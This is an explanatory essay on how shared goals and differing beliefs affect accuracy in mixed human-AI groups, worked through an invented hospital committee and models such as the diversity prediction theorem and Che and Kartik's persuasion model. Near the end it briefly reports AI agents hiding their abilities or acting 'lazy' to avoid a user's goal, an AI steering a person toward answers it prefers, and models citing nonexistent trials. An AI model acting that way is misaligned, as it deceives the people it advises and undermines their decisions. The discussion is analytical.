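# Shared Goals and Diverse Beliefs in Mixed Human-AI Decision-Making

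## What a mixed group of people and AI agents shares, and where its members differ

In a mixed group, people and AI agents both contribute judgements to one decision. An AI agent here means an AI system, usually built on a language model, that contributes its own judgements or messages. An AI adviser has a smaller role, giving a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Research on collective intelligence, the study of how groups solve problems better than their members would alone, at first covered only groups of people. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, review how the field has since expanded to include AI, and they expect AI's role to range from an assisting tool to a participating member.

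*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger et al., 2025) reports one of the larger tests, which compared physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written patient cases with those of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The physicians and models answered separately, and a weighted rule merged their lists. Groups with both physicians and models did better than groups of only physicians or only models because physicians and models often made different mistakes. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, depending on the model. Much stronger models have since replaced these five, so the percentages are dated, but merging answers can still improve accuracy when members make different mistakes.

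An invented hospital committee of four doctors and three AI agents illustrates that arithmetic. It accepts or rejects proposed treatment protocols, which are written rules for treating a given condition. All seven members have a shared goal, meaning an outcome that they are all trying to bring about and by which they would judge the decision afterwards. Their goal is that as few patients as possible are harmed. For the agents, this means that the hospital has instructed them to judge protocols by that standard and they do so. What follows doesn't depend on whether an agent wants anything in a richer sense.

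### Goals, frameworks, evidence and beliefs

Members of the committee can share a goal and still differ in their conceptual frameworks, evidence and beliefs. A conceptual framework is the set of categories, terms and assumptions a member uses to describe a problem before answering it. For example, one doctor counts anything that goes wrong within thirty days of treatment as a complication, while an agent that works mostly from trial reports counts only the events those reports list, which leaves out a fall on the ward. Members may also have different evidence, since the doctors remember patients and the agents can search the published trials and the hospital's database. Finally, they may differ in their beliefs, meaning what they take to be true or likely. One member may put the complication rate of a new protocol at 6% and another at 15%.

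Goals and beliefs need the most care to distinguish because a difference in either can produce the same disagreement. A doctor who votes against a protocol may think it harms patients, or may think it harmless but dislike its effect on the department's budget. Cui and Yasseri warn more generally that a system's goal can diverge from its members' own objectives. One rough test is to give both sides a complication figure that they both accept. If they then agree, they differed only in what they believed. If the vote still splits, they differ in what they want or in how much risk they will tolerate.

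A doctor who wants a protocol rejected for budget reasons has a motive to quote a high figure, and colleagues cannot easily tell a skewed estimate from an honest one. When the members share a goal, an unusual estimate is worth asking about, because whoever gave it may have seen something the others missed.

### Divergence and misalignment

Differences in framework are harder to spot than differences in belief. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, give the two names. Divergence is a difference in conclusions. For a yes-or-no question they measure it as the gap between two people's probabilities, so a doctor who is 90% sure that a protocol is safe and an agent that gives 40% diverge by 0.5. Their historical case is Galileo, who held that the sun was the centre of the universe, against Pope Urban VIII, who held that the Earth was. Misalignment is a difference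 in how two agents represent the problem in the first place. (Writers on AI safety mostly use the word for a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Here it has nothing to do with goals, and amounts to a difference in conceptual framework.)

Misalignment and divergence can each occur without the other. Early Earth-centred and sun-centred models of the heavens had quite different structures but predicted nearly the same positions for the planets. Two astronomers using different models were misaligned, but they would have given much the same date for an eclipse, with hardly any divergence. On the committee, an agent that sorts patients by type of operation and a doctor who sorts them by frailty may both estimate a 12% complication rate and vote the same way for years, until a protocol comes up for frail patients having a minor operation. More familiar is divergence without misalignment,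 as when two doctors define a complication identically and consider the same kinds of patient, but estimate 6% and 15% because they have seen different wards.

The difference matters because the usual remedy for disagreement, giving everyone the same data, assumes a common framework. Oktar and colleagues give another counterexample from astronomy. Observers saw that the stars stay the same size all year. People who put the Earth at the centre took this as confirmation, since the stars would then always be equally far away. Their opponents also took it as confirmation, because they thought the stars were too distant for the Earth's movement to make a visible difference. Something similar could easily happen on the committee. Suppose a protocol sends patients home two days earlier and the recorded complications fall. A member who thinks of complications as events on the ward will conclude that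 the protocol is safer, while a member who thinks of them as harm caused by the treatment, wherever it appears, will suspect that the harm has moved to the patients' homes, and more of the same records will not settle their disagreement.

Agreement can hide misalignment. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, and Oktar and colleagues point out that this training reduces divergence by rewarding outputs the raters agree with. A model trained this way could still represent the problem very differently from the raters and tend not to show it. So an agent that has matched the doctors on the last twenty protocols may still mean something different by "complication". People have the same trouble with one another. In work that Oktar and colleagues cite, Marti and colleagues collected similarity ratings for words naming common animals and politicians. They found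 some 10 to 30 variants of even these simple concepts in the population, while the participants wrongly assumed that others shared their own.

Similarity ratings can also help check whether members see the same relations between items. Each member rates how alike various pairs of items are, such as a wound infection and a blood clot, or a blood clot and a fall, and the organiser compares the patterns. Only the relations matter, so if what looks red to one person looks green to another, the two can still work together as long as both rate red as closer to purple than to green.

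### Why an average can be more accurate than the members

Suppose the committee has agreed on what counts as a complication, and three members now estimate the complication rate for a new protocol. A doctor says 6%, an AI agent 12% and another doctor 15%. The true rate, which nobody knows yet, is 10%. The estimates average 11%, which is closer to the true rate than any one of them.

Part of this is luck and part is mathematics. The mathematical part is an identity that the social scientist Scott Page named the diversity prediction theorem. Write *t* for the truth, *x* for a member's estimate and *m* for the mean of the estimates. Then

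(*m* − *t*)² = average of (*x* − *t*)² − average of (*x* − *m*)²

The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their estimates. Each member's error is the difference between their estimate and the mean plus the difference between the mean and the truth. When these errors are squared and averaged, the cross term drops out because differences from a mean add up to zero. This holds even if the members did not judge independently, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes. Since spread cannot be negative, the squared error of the group's average is never larger than the members' average squared error.

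In the example, the squared errors are 16, 4 and 25, so the average member error is 15. The squared distances from the mean of 11 are 25, 1 and 16, so the spread is 14. The group error is 15 − 14 = 1. The table compares this with other ways the estimates could have fallen, with all errors in squared percentage points.

| Three estimates (%) | Mean | Average member error | Spread | Group error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
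| 6, 12, 15 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 11, 11, 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 12, 15, 18 | 15 | 31 | 6 | 25 |
| 3, 12, 21 | 12 | 58 | 54 | 4 |

When the members talk, the agent explains its 12% estimate fluently and both doctors adopt it (second row of the table). One doctor's error falls from four points to two and the other's from five to two, so the members' average squared error falls from 15 to 4. The group's squared error, however, rises from 1 to 4. If the existing treatment has a known complication rate of 11.5%, the committee would have accepted the better protocol before the conversation but rejects it afterwards, even though no member's estimate has got worse.

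The group became less accurate because its mean shifted, and the mean shifted because the doctors gave the agent's figure more than an equal share of the weight. Had all three converged on 11%, their original mean, the members would have gained even more accuracy on average and the group would have lost none. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) gives the general rule that the change in average member error equals the change in group error plus the change in spread. Here that is −11 = 3 − 14. When members converge completely, they lose accuracy on average only if the group's error rises by more than the spread they gave up. In this case it would have to rise by more than 14, as it would if they agreed on 15%.

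Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six published datasets to test whether groups really behave this way. The spread of estimates fell in 90% of 2,236 trials and rose in 9%. Even in groups whose average got worse, people who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, both when they saw one another's numbers on an equal footing and when they discussed freely. But when one person had far more influence than the rest and the group's average got worse, revising helped no more often than chance. The participants were all people making numerical estimates, so the results do not show how much weight a doctor gives to an agent. They do suggest that members will often leave a discussion better informed, and with good reason to feel so, even though the figure the group acts on has got worse. The members' accuracy is what matters if each doctor then treats patients separately,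 while the group's accuracy matters for a committee that gives a single verdict.

The example can also mislead in the other direction, by making spread look valuable in itself. In the table's last row, the spread is nearly four times as large as at the start, and the group error is four times as large. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a post on a mathematical philosophy blog, correctly explains that when two sets of estimates have the same average member error, the more varied set has the more accurate mean. But adding variety usually changes the average member error too. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of Page's work with Lu Hong, stresses that high diversity requires an average error at least as high, which follows from the identity because the group error cannot be negative.

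Spread helps when the errors lie on different sides of the truth. In the row with 12, 15 and 18, every estimate is too high. By the theorem, the spread of 6 still makes the group's squared error lower than its members' average squared error, but only because squaring gives extra weight to the large error of the member at 18. In percentage points, the members are off by 2, 5 and 8, an average of 5, and their mean is also off by 5. No errors cancel, and the member who said 12 would have done better alone. In the original example, the members' errors average 3.7 points but their mean is off by 1, because one doctor's underestimate offsets the others' overestimates.

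### Erring on the same cases

It takes many protocols to tell whether members' errors tend to cancel. Error correlation measures how strongly members tend to be wrong on the same cases, from 0 if their mistakes are unrelated to 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this for accept-or-reject verdicts with a hypothetical hospital audit of 1,000 cases, in which the clinician is wrong on 95, the model on 75, and both on 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 7 cases (7.5% of 95), so they fail together about twice as often as expected by chance. The correlation is only about 0.1, however, which makes the overlap easy to dismiss.

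Accuracy figures alone do not show how much the clinician's and the model's errors overlap. The model in the audit is wrong on 75 cases but right on 80 of the clinician's 95 mistakes. Another model with 75 errors could make all of them on cases the clinician also gets wrong, and it would then be right on only 20 of those 95. Amoei and colleagues conclude that a unanimous vote is not necessarily reassuring, since agreement may be shared success or shared failure.

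Separately built systems can still make the same errors. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson (1986) ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each and found that they failed together substantially more often than independence predicted. Some inputs are harder for everyone. Language models can also favor the same method. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports that leading models, asked repeatedly to prove that there are infinitely many primes, gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 others. The paper uses "epistemic diversity" for the range of valid answers and lines of reasoning that one model offers, as distinct from the diversity of the people a model represents. For a group, the term covers differences among members in beliefs, evidence,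 methods or conceptual frameworks. Adding three agents to the committee may therefore add very little epistemic diversity, even though it adds three votes.

A mixed group is hard to design because the measures that help its members cooperate also make their errors more alike. If the committee agrees on its terms, shares one file of evidence and trusts its members, it can settle a dispute about a protocol as a dispute about facts. But then everyone relies on evidence with the same gaps, a shared definition leaves the same patients out of everyone's count, and members find it easier to adopt a trusted colleague's figure than to contest it. Keeping members apart in every respect would not help, since people who mean different things by "complication" cannot learn much from each other's estimates. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and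 Alignment* that disagreement can improve judgement even on questions with an objective answer, but only where the differences bear on the task. A doctor who has watched patients relapse at home differs from the rest of the committee in a relevant way, while an agent that merely reports its rates per week when everyone else reports them per month does not.

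## Why shared goals can narrow what a group believes

A shared goal lets the committee's members treat an odd estimate as a clue instead of an attempt to sway the decision. Whether it also makes them look for evidence depends on what they believe. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) model a decision maker who relies on one adviser for information. The two would want the same decision if they knew the facts, and differ only in their prior beliefs, meaning what each thinks likely before any evidence arrives. Every possible adviser in the model has the same skill and the same costs, so disagreement can help only by changing how the adviser behaves.

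### Same goal, different starting point

Suppose the committee's chair, one of the four doctors, must choose the complication rate that the hospital will plan for under a new protocol, and she asks a surgeon on the committee to look for evidence. Her best guess is 10% and his is 14%, and each knows the other's guess. Both want to minimize the squared difference between the planning figure and the true rate.

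The surgeon decides how hard to search. The harder he searches, the more time it takes and the more likely he is to find an informative study. The chair can neither observe that time nor pay him for it. If he finds a study, he can show it to her or keep quiet, but he cannot fake one. The chair then sets the figure based on what she has seen.

One study does not settle the question. Suppose each person's uncertainty about the true rate has a variance of 8 squared points, a typical error of just under three points, and the study is equally noisy. (The numbers are invented and the formulas are Che and Kartik's.) Bayes' rule then moves each of them halfway from their own guess to the study's result. If the study reports 12%, the chair moves to 11% and the surgeon to 13%. The gap between them shrinks from four points to two, as it would whatever the study reported.

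### The motive to persuade

If the surgeon finds no study, the chair will plan for 10%. He thinks this is four points too low, which adds 16 to the squared error he expects, and his own uncertainty adds 8, for a total of 24. If he finds a study and shows it to her, he expects a remaining gap of two points, which adds 4, and the remaining uncertainty adds another 4, for a total of 8. Finding a study is therefore worth 16 to him. A colleague who shares the chair's guess of 10% expects a squared error of 8 without a study and 4 with one, so the same study is worth only 4 to that colleague.

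The extra 12 is what Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive. With a gap of *d* points and a weight *w* on the evidence (here one half), it equals *d*² − (1 − *w*)²*d*², which is zero when the two agree and grows with the square of the gap. The surgeon expects the study to report about 14% and raise the chair's estimate to about 12%. The chair expects it to report about 10% and lower the surgeon's estimate. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that, in general, each of two people expects new evidence to move the other, on average, towards their own starting view. The surgeon's confidence is enough to make him search, even though he and the chair cannot both be right about where the evidence will point.

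### Selective disclosure and the cost of silence

The surgeon may withhold evidence even when he and the chair want the same outcome. Suppose he finds a study that reports a complication rate of 8%. After reading it, he puts the true rate at 11%, while the chair would plan for 9% if she read it. If he doesn't show it to her, she will stay near 10%, which he thinks is closer to the truth, so he leaves it out for the patients' sake. He would show her a study that found no complications, because it would lower his own estimate to 7%, and reading it would bring her closer to that figure.

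The chair can work this out too. When the surgeon reports nothing, she cannot tell whether his search failed or he found a low figure and withheld it. Suppose she thinks he had an even chance of finding a study. In the model's equilibrium, where each responds as well as possible to the other, she lowers her figure to about 9.5% when she hears nothing, and he withholds any result between about 1% and 9%. Given her beliefs about the true rate, she would expect almost four in ten studies to fall in that range.

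Che and Kartik call the chair's downward adjustment the prejudicial effect, and it gives the surgeon another reason to search. If he comes back with nothing, her estimate now falls to 9.5%, and he expects a loss of 28 instead of 24, so evidence is worth at least 20 to him. The chair has no such suspicion of a like-minded adviser, because she knows he has nothing to gain by hiding a result.

### How much difference is best

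If every adviser searched equally hard, the chair would do best with a like-minded one, because he would hide nothing from her. But advisers who disagree with her search harder, so she has to balance an adviser's chance of finding evidence with his chance of showing it to her. The table uses invented chances for three advisers.

| Adviser's starting belief | Chance of finding evidence | Chance of revealing it | Chance that it reaches the chair |
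| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the chair's | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Moderately different | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Extremely different | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

The extreme adviser finds evidence far more often than the like-minded one but gets it to the chair hardly more often. This arithmetic is simpler than the full model, in which the chair treats silence as evidence and adjusts her figure. It also counts every study as equally useful, although the studies an adviser hides all lean the same way.

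Che and Kartik prove that a chair who can choose from a wide range of advisers does better with one who disagrees with her slightly than with one who agrees, however noisy the evidence. The proof compares how fast the benefit and the harm of disagreement shrink as the gap closes. Halving a small gap cuts the adviser's motive to persuade to a quarter. It also halves the range of results the adviser hides and cuts the squared error from each hidden result to a quarter, so the chair's loss from hidden evidence falls to about an eighth. When the gap is small enough, the gain from the adviser's motive to persuade is therefore larger than the loss from hidden evidence. The proof does not show how large the best gap is.

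An extreme adviser can be a poor choice even when he cannot hide evidence. In the basic model with public evidence, the chair would pick the most extreme adviser available because he searches hardest. Che and Kartik then suppose that she tends to ignore results far from what she expected, or that she takes a surprising result as a sign that the adviser is incompetent. An extreme adviser foresees this and searches less. Che and Kartik conclude that organisations should choose smaller differences of opinion when they know little about an adviser's competence. A hospital that has just installed an AI agent is in this position.

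Other models also find that disagreement can help. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, gives conditions under which, for almost every pair of starting beliefs, one party gains by supplying information to the other, even where it would gain nothing if both started from the same belief. Bonomi (2025), in *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion*, models two-person teams that choose between equally good ways of producing something. Pairs who disagree produce more on average than any like-minded pair and are better off themselves, so a manager can maximize output by pairing people with opposed beliefs.

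These gains are harder to get when members do not know each other's starting beliefs. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2012) finds that when starting beliefs are independent, some private information is never revealed, and in large groups communication breaks down entirely. A doctor who hears a colleague say 14% cannot tell whether the figure comes from a study or from the colleague's pessimism. The paper also finds that when starting beliefs are correlated, all private information is eventually revealed.

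### When the adviser has another goal, or makes the decision

Differences in goals are less useful. Imagine a ward manager who agrees with the chair that the rate is about 10% but wants the hospital to plan for four points above the true rate, because a higher figure brings his ward more nurses. Evidence will not move the chair closer to the figure he wants. The table compares him with the like-minded colleague and the surgeon, and adds a case in which the surgeon sets the figure himself. It assumes that everyone sees any study that turns up, which removes the effects of silence.

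| Who searches | Who sets the figure | Searcher's expected loss without a study | With a study | Value of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like-minded colleague | Chair | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Surgeon who believes 14% | Chair | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Ward manager who wants four points extra | Chair | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Surgeon who believes 14% | Surgeon | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The ward manager dislikes the chair's figure of 10% as much as the surgeon does, but he has no more reason to search than the like-minded colleague. When he can hide results, he searches somewhat harder to avoid suspicion, but he also hides more. In a numerical example from Che and Kartik, the decision maker does worse with an adviser whose preferences differ slightly from hers than with a like-minded one, and does better only when the difference is large.

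Mismatched preferences can help for an unrelated reason. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) models an AI assistant that presents a few options to a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. The person chooses better when the alternatives are clearly poor. In this model, an assistant therefore always helps if it misjudges which options are worthless to the person, but always harms if it misjudges the most valuable ones.

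Delegating the decision can also remove the persuasion motive. Aghion and Tirole argued in 1997 that an agent with authority will show more initiative, because nobody can overrule how he uses what he finds. The table shows that gain, as the surgeon's expected loss with a study falls from 8 to 4 when he sets the figure himself. But his loss without a study falls much further, from 24 to 8, because he can plan for 14%, so he has less to gain from a study. Che and Kartik call this complacency. In their version where both parties can search and any discovery is public, the chair searches harder after delegating because she now has someone to persuade, but she is still better off keeping the decision, however far apart their beliefs are.

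### What shared beliefs bring to an organisation

Agreement makes much of a group's work easier, but it can also reduce the search for evidence. Van den Steen (2010), in *Culture Clash*, models corporate culture as shared beliefs and values and studies mergers between two firms with different cultures. In the model, shared beliefs and values lead to more delegation, less monitoring, more communication, faster coordination, greater effort in carrying out decisions and greater satisfaction. They also lead to less experimentation and less information collection.

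Che and Kartik's surgeon works harder at gathering evidence when he disagrees, while Van den Steen's employees work harder at carrying out decisions when they agree. For example, a surgeon who doubts a new protocol will look for a trial that might change the chair's mind, and a nurse who believes in it will follow it carefully. Van den Steen also finds that shared beliefs reduce influence activities, the effort people put into swaying those who decide. This saves time if the effort is only lobbying, but if people sway the chair by finding studies, as they do in Che and Kartik's model, the committee loses some of its evidence.

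This suggests that agreement is more valuable when the committee has less left to find out. A hospital mostly needs people to carry out a protocol that many good trials support, but it needs them to investigate further when deciding whether to adopt one supported by only two small trials.

### From a shared goal to similar beliefs

In these models, a shared goal narrows beliefs only indirectly, mainly through how the group selects its members, how much reason they have to search, and how they influence one another. The chair and the surgeon share a goal, yet they can read the same study and still end up two points apart. Che and Kartik give the example of a firm whose employees all want to invest in the better of two technologies but disagree about which one it is.

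Van den Steen (2005) describes selection as one of two mechanisms that produce shared beliefs in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*. When performance depends on correct decisions, people prefer colleagues who share their beliefs, because they expect those colleagues to do what they think is right. A shared goal strengthens this preference. A committee chair who cares a great deal about patients and is sure that a certain drug is dangerous will want members who think so too, but a chair who didn't care about patients would have little reason to mind who the members were. Van den Steen predicts that beliefs will be most alike in older and successful firms whose employees make important decisions, and that early hires matter most. He also concludes that, from an outsider's point of view, firms on average invest too much in having employees who think alike.

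A hospital could unintentionally select AI agents in the same way. If it tries several and keeps those whose verdicts on past protocols matched the doctors' own, it will have selected for the doctors' beliefs, including their mistakes. There is some evidence that people do not always want an AI that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice on dilemmas and favoured an AI adviser that reasoned from their own values but recommended a different decision. However, the paper also cites earlier studies in which people favoured AI responses that agreed with their views. Reading advice on a dilemma is also a weaker test of this preference than choosing a colleague who will vote against you.

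Efforts to strengthen a shared purpose can also narrow what people say. In *Engineering Commonality*, Tirole (2025) observes that organisations build cohesion by cultivating stories of shared purpose, encouraging personal bonds and regulating acceptable discourse. He lists common prior beliefs, alongside shared interests, as a reason colleagues feel they have much in common. Members who get on well may therefore attribute this to their shared goal when it comes partly from shared assumptions.

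The incentive to search weakens once beliefs are close, because nobody is left to persuade. AI advice can weaken it further even when nobody's goals change. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who either accepts an AI's answer or works the problem out alone. The person accepts unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the ratio of effort to stakes. If that ratio is one tenth, a doctor who would be right 85% of the time rationally accepts the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time. The paper proposes a bonus for deciding independently.

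Even accurate advice can have this effect. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study an AI signal that reaches a person before they decide how much more information to gather. They judge the quality of the final decision without counting the effort spent on it. Advice never makes decisions worse on average if only two states of the world are possible, such as ill or not ill, but it can if there are three.

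In their example, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 from treatment, 30% are at low risk and gain 1, and the other 60% have a condition that makes them lose 3 if treated. Without advice, the doctor runs some tests. At the testing cost Chen and colleagues assume, she treats about 86% of the severely ill, 44% of the low-risk patients and 1% of those whom treatment harms, for an average benefit of 0.36 per patient.

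Suppose she now gets an AI adviser that identifies the severely ill without error. She treats all of them, which gives an average benefit of 0.30 across all patients. Among the rest, patients whom treatment would harm outnumber low-risk patients, whom it would help, by two to one. Telling them apart is no longer worth the effort to her, so she stops testing and treats none of them. The average benefit was 0.36 before she had the adviser, so it has fallen. She has less work and is better off by her own accounting, but the low-risk patients miss out on treatment that would have helped them. Chen and colleagues call this concentrated shutdown.

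Van den Steen's other mechanism, shared learning, is a form of mutual influence that makes beliefs converge over time. Convergence is harmless if everyone sees all the evidence. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, show how it can go wrong even among ideal members. They simulated groups of 100 agents who all sought the truth, shared evidence cooperatively and updated their beliefs perfectly. Each agent began with one piece of evidence, which for some was misleading by chance. The agents then met in pairs and exchanged their best evidence, choosing items for or against in proportion to their current beliefs. Stein and colleagues varied how much evidence agents could exchange at each meeting and how strongly they tended to meet others with similar beliefs.

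When agents met freely and exchanged a lot of evidence, the whole group converged on the truth. When they exchanged a lot but mostly met agents like themselves, the group split into two confident camps and its beliefs were the least accurate, because misled agents kept giving each other misleading evidence. Over 70,000 runs, the tendency to meet similar others reduced the gains of initially misled agents (standardised effect −0.47) much more than the capacity to exchange more evidence increased them (0.17). Even in the worst conditions, agents usually ended up somewhat better informed than they started.

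The agents are simulated, and Stein and colleagues describe the work as a thought experiment. A committee of seven that reads everything together would be closer to the favourable case. The result applies more directly to a chair who, before each meeting, consults only the doctor and the agent who usually agree with her.

### Where AI agents fit the theory badly

The persuasion motive works because searching is a private burden that a person would rather avoid. An AI agent's search uses computing time, which the hospital pays for and can set in advance. A different starting belief will therefore not make an agent search harder, as it does the surgeon, unless the agent's instructions or training happen to have that effect. Agents can still put in too little effort. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which examines whether AI has the same incentive problems as people, notes that some agents have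 hidden their true abilities or acted "lazy" to avoid a user's goal, and that it is hard to tell an agent everything a person wants.

The need to persuade others gives people a reason to search for information. When a doctor decides with the help of an AI adviser, the AI has to do the persuading, although searching takes it little effort. The doctor has nobody to persuade, and so has less reason to make the much greater effort that searching takes a person. Doctors on a committee keep this motive because each of them still has to win over the others, but they lose much of it if they all defer to the same agent.

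*The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a paper on markets where people and AI agents trade on forecasts, notes that as AI makes information easier to process, some of it may become less valuable to process, which changes who bothers to acquire it. The paper also treats agreement among copies of one agent as a single source. Three copies searching the same databases could save the doctors much reading but leave the committee with fewer independent readings of the evidence than before.

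Che and Kartik also assume that each person has a fixed starting belief that the other knows. But an AI agent's estimate can change with the wording of a question, an operator can set it by instruction, and language models tend to drift towards agreement in discussion. Copies of one model also start with similar beliefs whatever their goals, partly because of how developers train them. A hospital could instruct one agent to argue that every protocol is more dangerous than it looks. But Che and Kartik suggest that playing devil's advocate makes a partner work harder only if the partner doesn't know the devil's advocate's real view. Doctors who know that the agent was told to object have less reason to treat its objection as a belief they must overcome.

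In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser can hide evidence but cannot invent it. A language model can cite a trial that does not exist, or describe a real one wrongly. Che and Kartik argue that their main results still hold if the adviser can distort evidence but faces a penalty for doing so, and a larger one when the evidence is strong. For an AI agent's reports, much of that penalty has to come from people who check the references.

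Advisers may also respond to one another's advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models an adviser who knows that the decision maker may also consult a personal AI and adjusts the recommendation to counteract the AI's advice. If a surgeon wants the chair to arrive at 14% and expects her to average his figure with an agent's 8%, he has a reason to say 20%. Asking him for studies as well as a figure makes it harder to exaggerate, since he can choose which studies to show but cannot easily alter what they report.

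The assumption of a shared goal may also fail, and then far more information can be lost. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) considers a person answering a series of yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that knows all the answers but wants the person to say yes as often as possible. When the AI uses the strategy that is best for itself, the person scores at most one and a half times what they would have scored alone. Someone who would have got half the answers right alone gets at most three quarters right. If the AI wanted the person to answer correctly, it would give them the answers.

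Few models of AI advice yet include differences of belief. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which studies how an algorithm should choose which facts to show a person, assumes that both sides start with correct beliefs and want the same thing, and leaves differing beliefs and preferences as an extension. Egorov and Sonin (2026) vary both in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. In their model, the political distortion in an AI's advice is smallest when a person's preferences and prior beliefs coincide and matters most when they diverge, contrary to the usual worry about echo chambers. On the committee, a doctor who hopes a protocol will succeed but expects it to fail may therefore need to check an AI adviser more carefully than one whose hopes and expectations match.

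## Deciding whether a decision needs different beliefs

Differences of belief help with some decisions much more than with others, so an organiser should ask what kind of decision a group faces before choosing its members. The hospital committee may have to make three kinds of decision about a single treatment protocol. Members estimate when the answer is already fixed but nobody knows it, such as the complication rate or whether the protocol is safer than the current treatment. They search when there are many possible answers and they could recognise a better one if somebody proposed it, as when they rewrite the protocol's doses, timings and discharge rules. They coordinate when the value of one member's choice depends on what the others choose. For example, if the three AI agents each book follow-up scans for a third of the patients, the best machine for one agent depends on where the others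 send theirs.

### Estimating a number or reaching a verdict

Differences between members help a numerical estimate when their errors fall on both sides of the truth, but the organiser loses some accuracy if getting those differences means accepting worse estimators. The same trade-off applies to yes-or-no decisions. Duijf's *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems* models a group that must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Members consult sources of information, each with its own fixed chance of pointing to the correct option. Each member sides with the majority of their sources, and the group sides with the majority of its members.

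Suppose three group members each consult three of 18 sources. In one of Duijf's examples, four sources are right 90% of the time and the rest are right half the time. Three experts who consult only the good sources will easily beat three members who between them consult nine of the bad ones. In another example, the four best sources are right 60% of the time and the other fourteen 59%. The experts share the same four sources, and a majority of them is right 64.8% of the time, as often as one expert alone. Three members who between them consult nine different 59% sources are individually right only 63.4% of the time, but their majority is right 69.6% of the time.

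Duijf then simulated teams of nine whose members each consulted five sources out of 13 or 17, and compared teams of the best individuals, the experts, with teams whose sources overlapped as little as possible. The varied teams were more accurate when the sources were right 70% or 75% of the time on average. The expert teams were more accurate when the average was 55% or 60%, because the varied teams then also used sources that were no better than chance, or worse. The results were similar whether members reported only their opinions or pooled their evidence. Any two experts disagreed in at most a quarter of cases, so a vote among them was never more than 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the best expert alone. On the committee, an agent that reads nurses' notes nobody else has seen will improve the verdicts if the notes tend to point the right way, but its vote will make them worse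 if the notes are mostly noise.

Votes can also overlap because members follow the same opinion leader. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, models this by having each member follow the leader with some probability instead of voting on their own judgement. Suppose members voting on their own judgement are 40 percentage points more likely to approve the correct option than any wrong one, and they follow the leader 10% of the time. By Karge's formula, widening that margin to 50 points would raise the accuracy the group can guarantee about as much as cutting the following from 10% to 3.6%. (The cut needed is the gain in margin, times one minus the chance of following, divided by one plus the original margin: 0.1 × 0.9 / 1.4 ≈ 0.064.) This guarantee is for the worst case, when the leader backs only wrong options, so a group with a good leader would gain less from independence.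 An AI agent that every doctor consults before voting could easily become the committee's opinion leader.

### Searching for a better solution

The best-known argument that a search needs variety is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In its simulation, the agents are simple computer procedures searching 2,000 solutions on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100 that every agent can read. An agent's heuristic, its rule for finding improvements, is an ordered list of three step lengths. An agent with the list 1, 4, 11 looks one place ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when none of its steps leads to one. The next agent carries on from there, and the search ends when no agent can improve the solution.

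With steps of up to 12 places, there are 1,320 possible agents. Hong and Page ranked them by the average value each reached alone, then compared the ten best with ten picked at random. In one typical run, the best ten averaged 87.1 alone and the random ten 85.6, but working together the best ten reached 93.2 and the random ten 94.7. Over 50 runs, the best ten averaged 92.6 together and the random ten 94.5. A group gets stuck only where every member is stuck, and the best ten tended to get stuck in the same places because they used similar steps. With twenty members, the gap shrank to about one point because the best twenty were more varied than the best ten.

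Hong and Page also prove a theorem, which rests on four conditions:

- No agent ever moves to a worse solution.
- No agent finds the best solution from every starting point.
- At every solution except the best, at least one agent in the pool would move on.
- One agent performs better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there is some group size and some larger number of candidates for which a randomly drawn group beats an equally large group of the best candidates. Both numbers are very large in the proof. A big enough random group contains every kind of agent, so some agent can always improve on the current solution until the group reaches the best one. A far larger set of candidates contains so many copies of the single best agent that the top performers are all copies of it, and they get stuck wherever one of them would.

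The theorem assumes shared goals, because all the agents rate solutions on the same scale. Suppose a surgeon on the committee valued early discharge above all and an AI agent valued few readmissions. The surgeon would shorten the hospital stay from five days to three, the agent would lengthen it again, and the search would never settle. The agents in the simulation also represent the problem the same way, since they all arrange the solutions on the same circle. Hong and Page point out that people who represent a problem differently may have trouble understanding each other's solutions. They suggest that firms may want people who represent a problem in similar ways but search for solutions differently.

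### Thompson's critique and the replies

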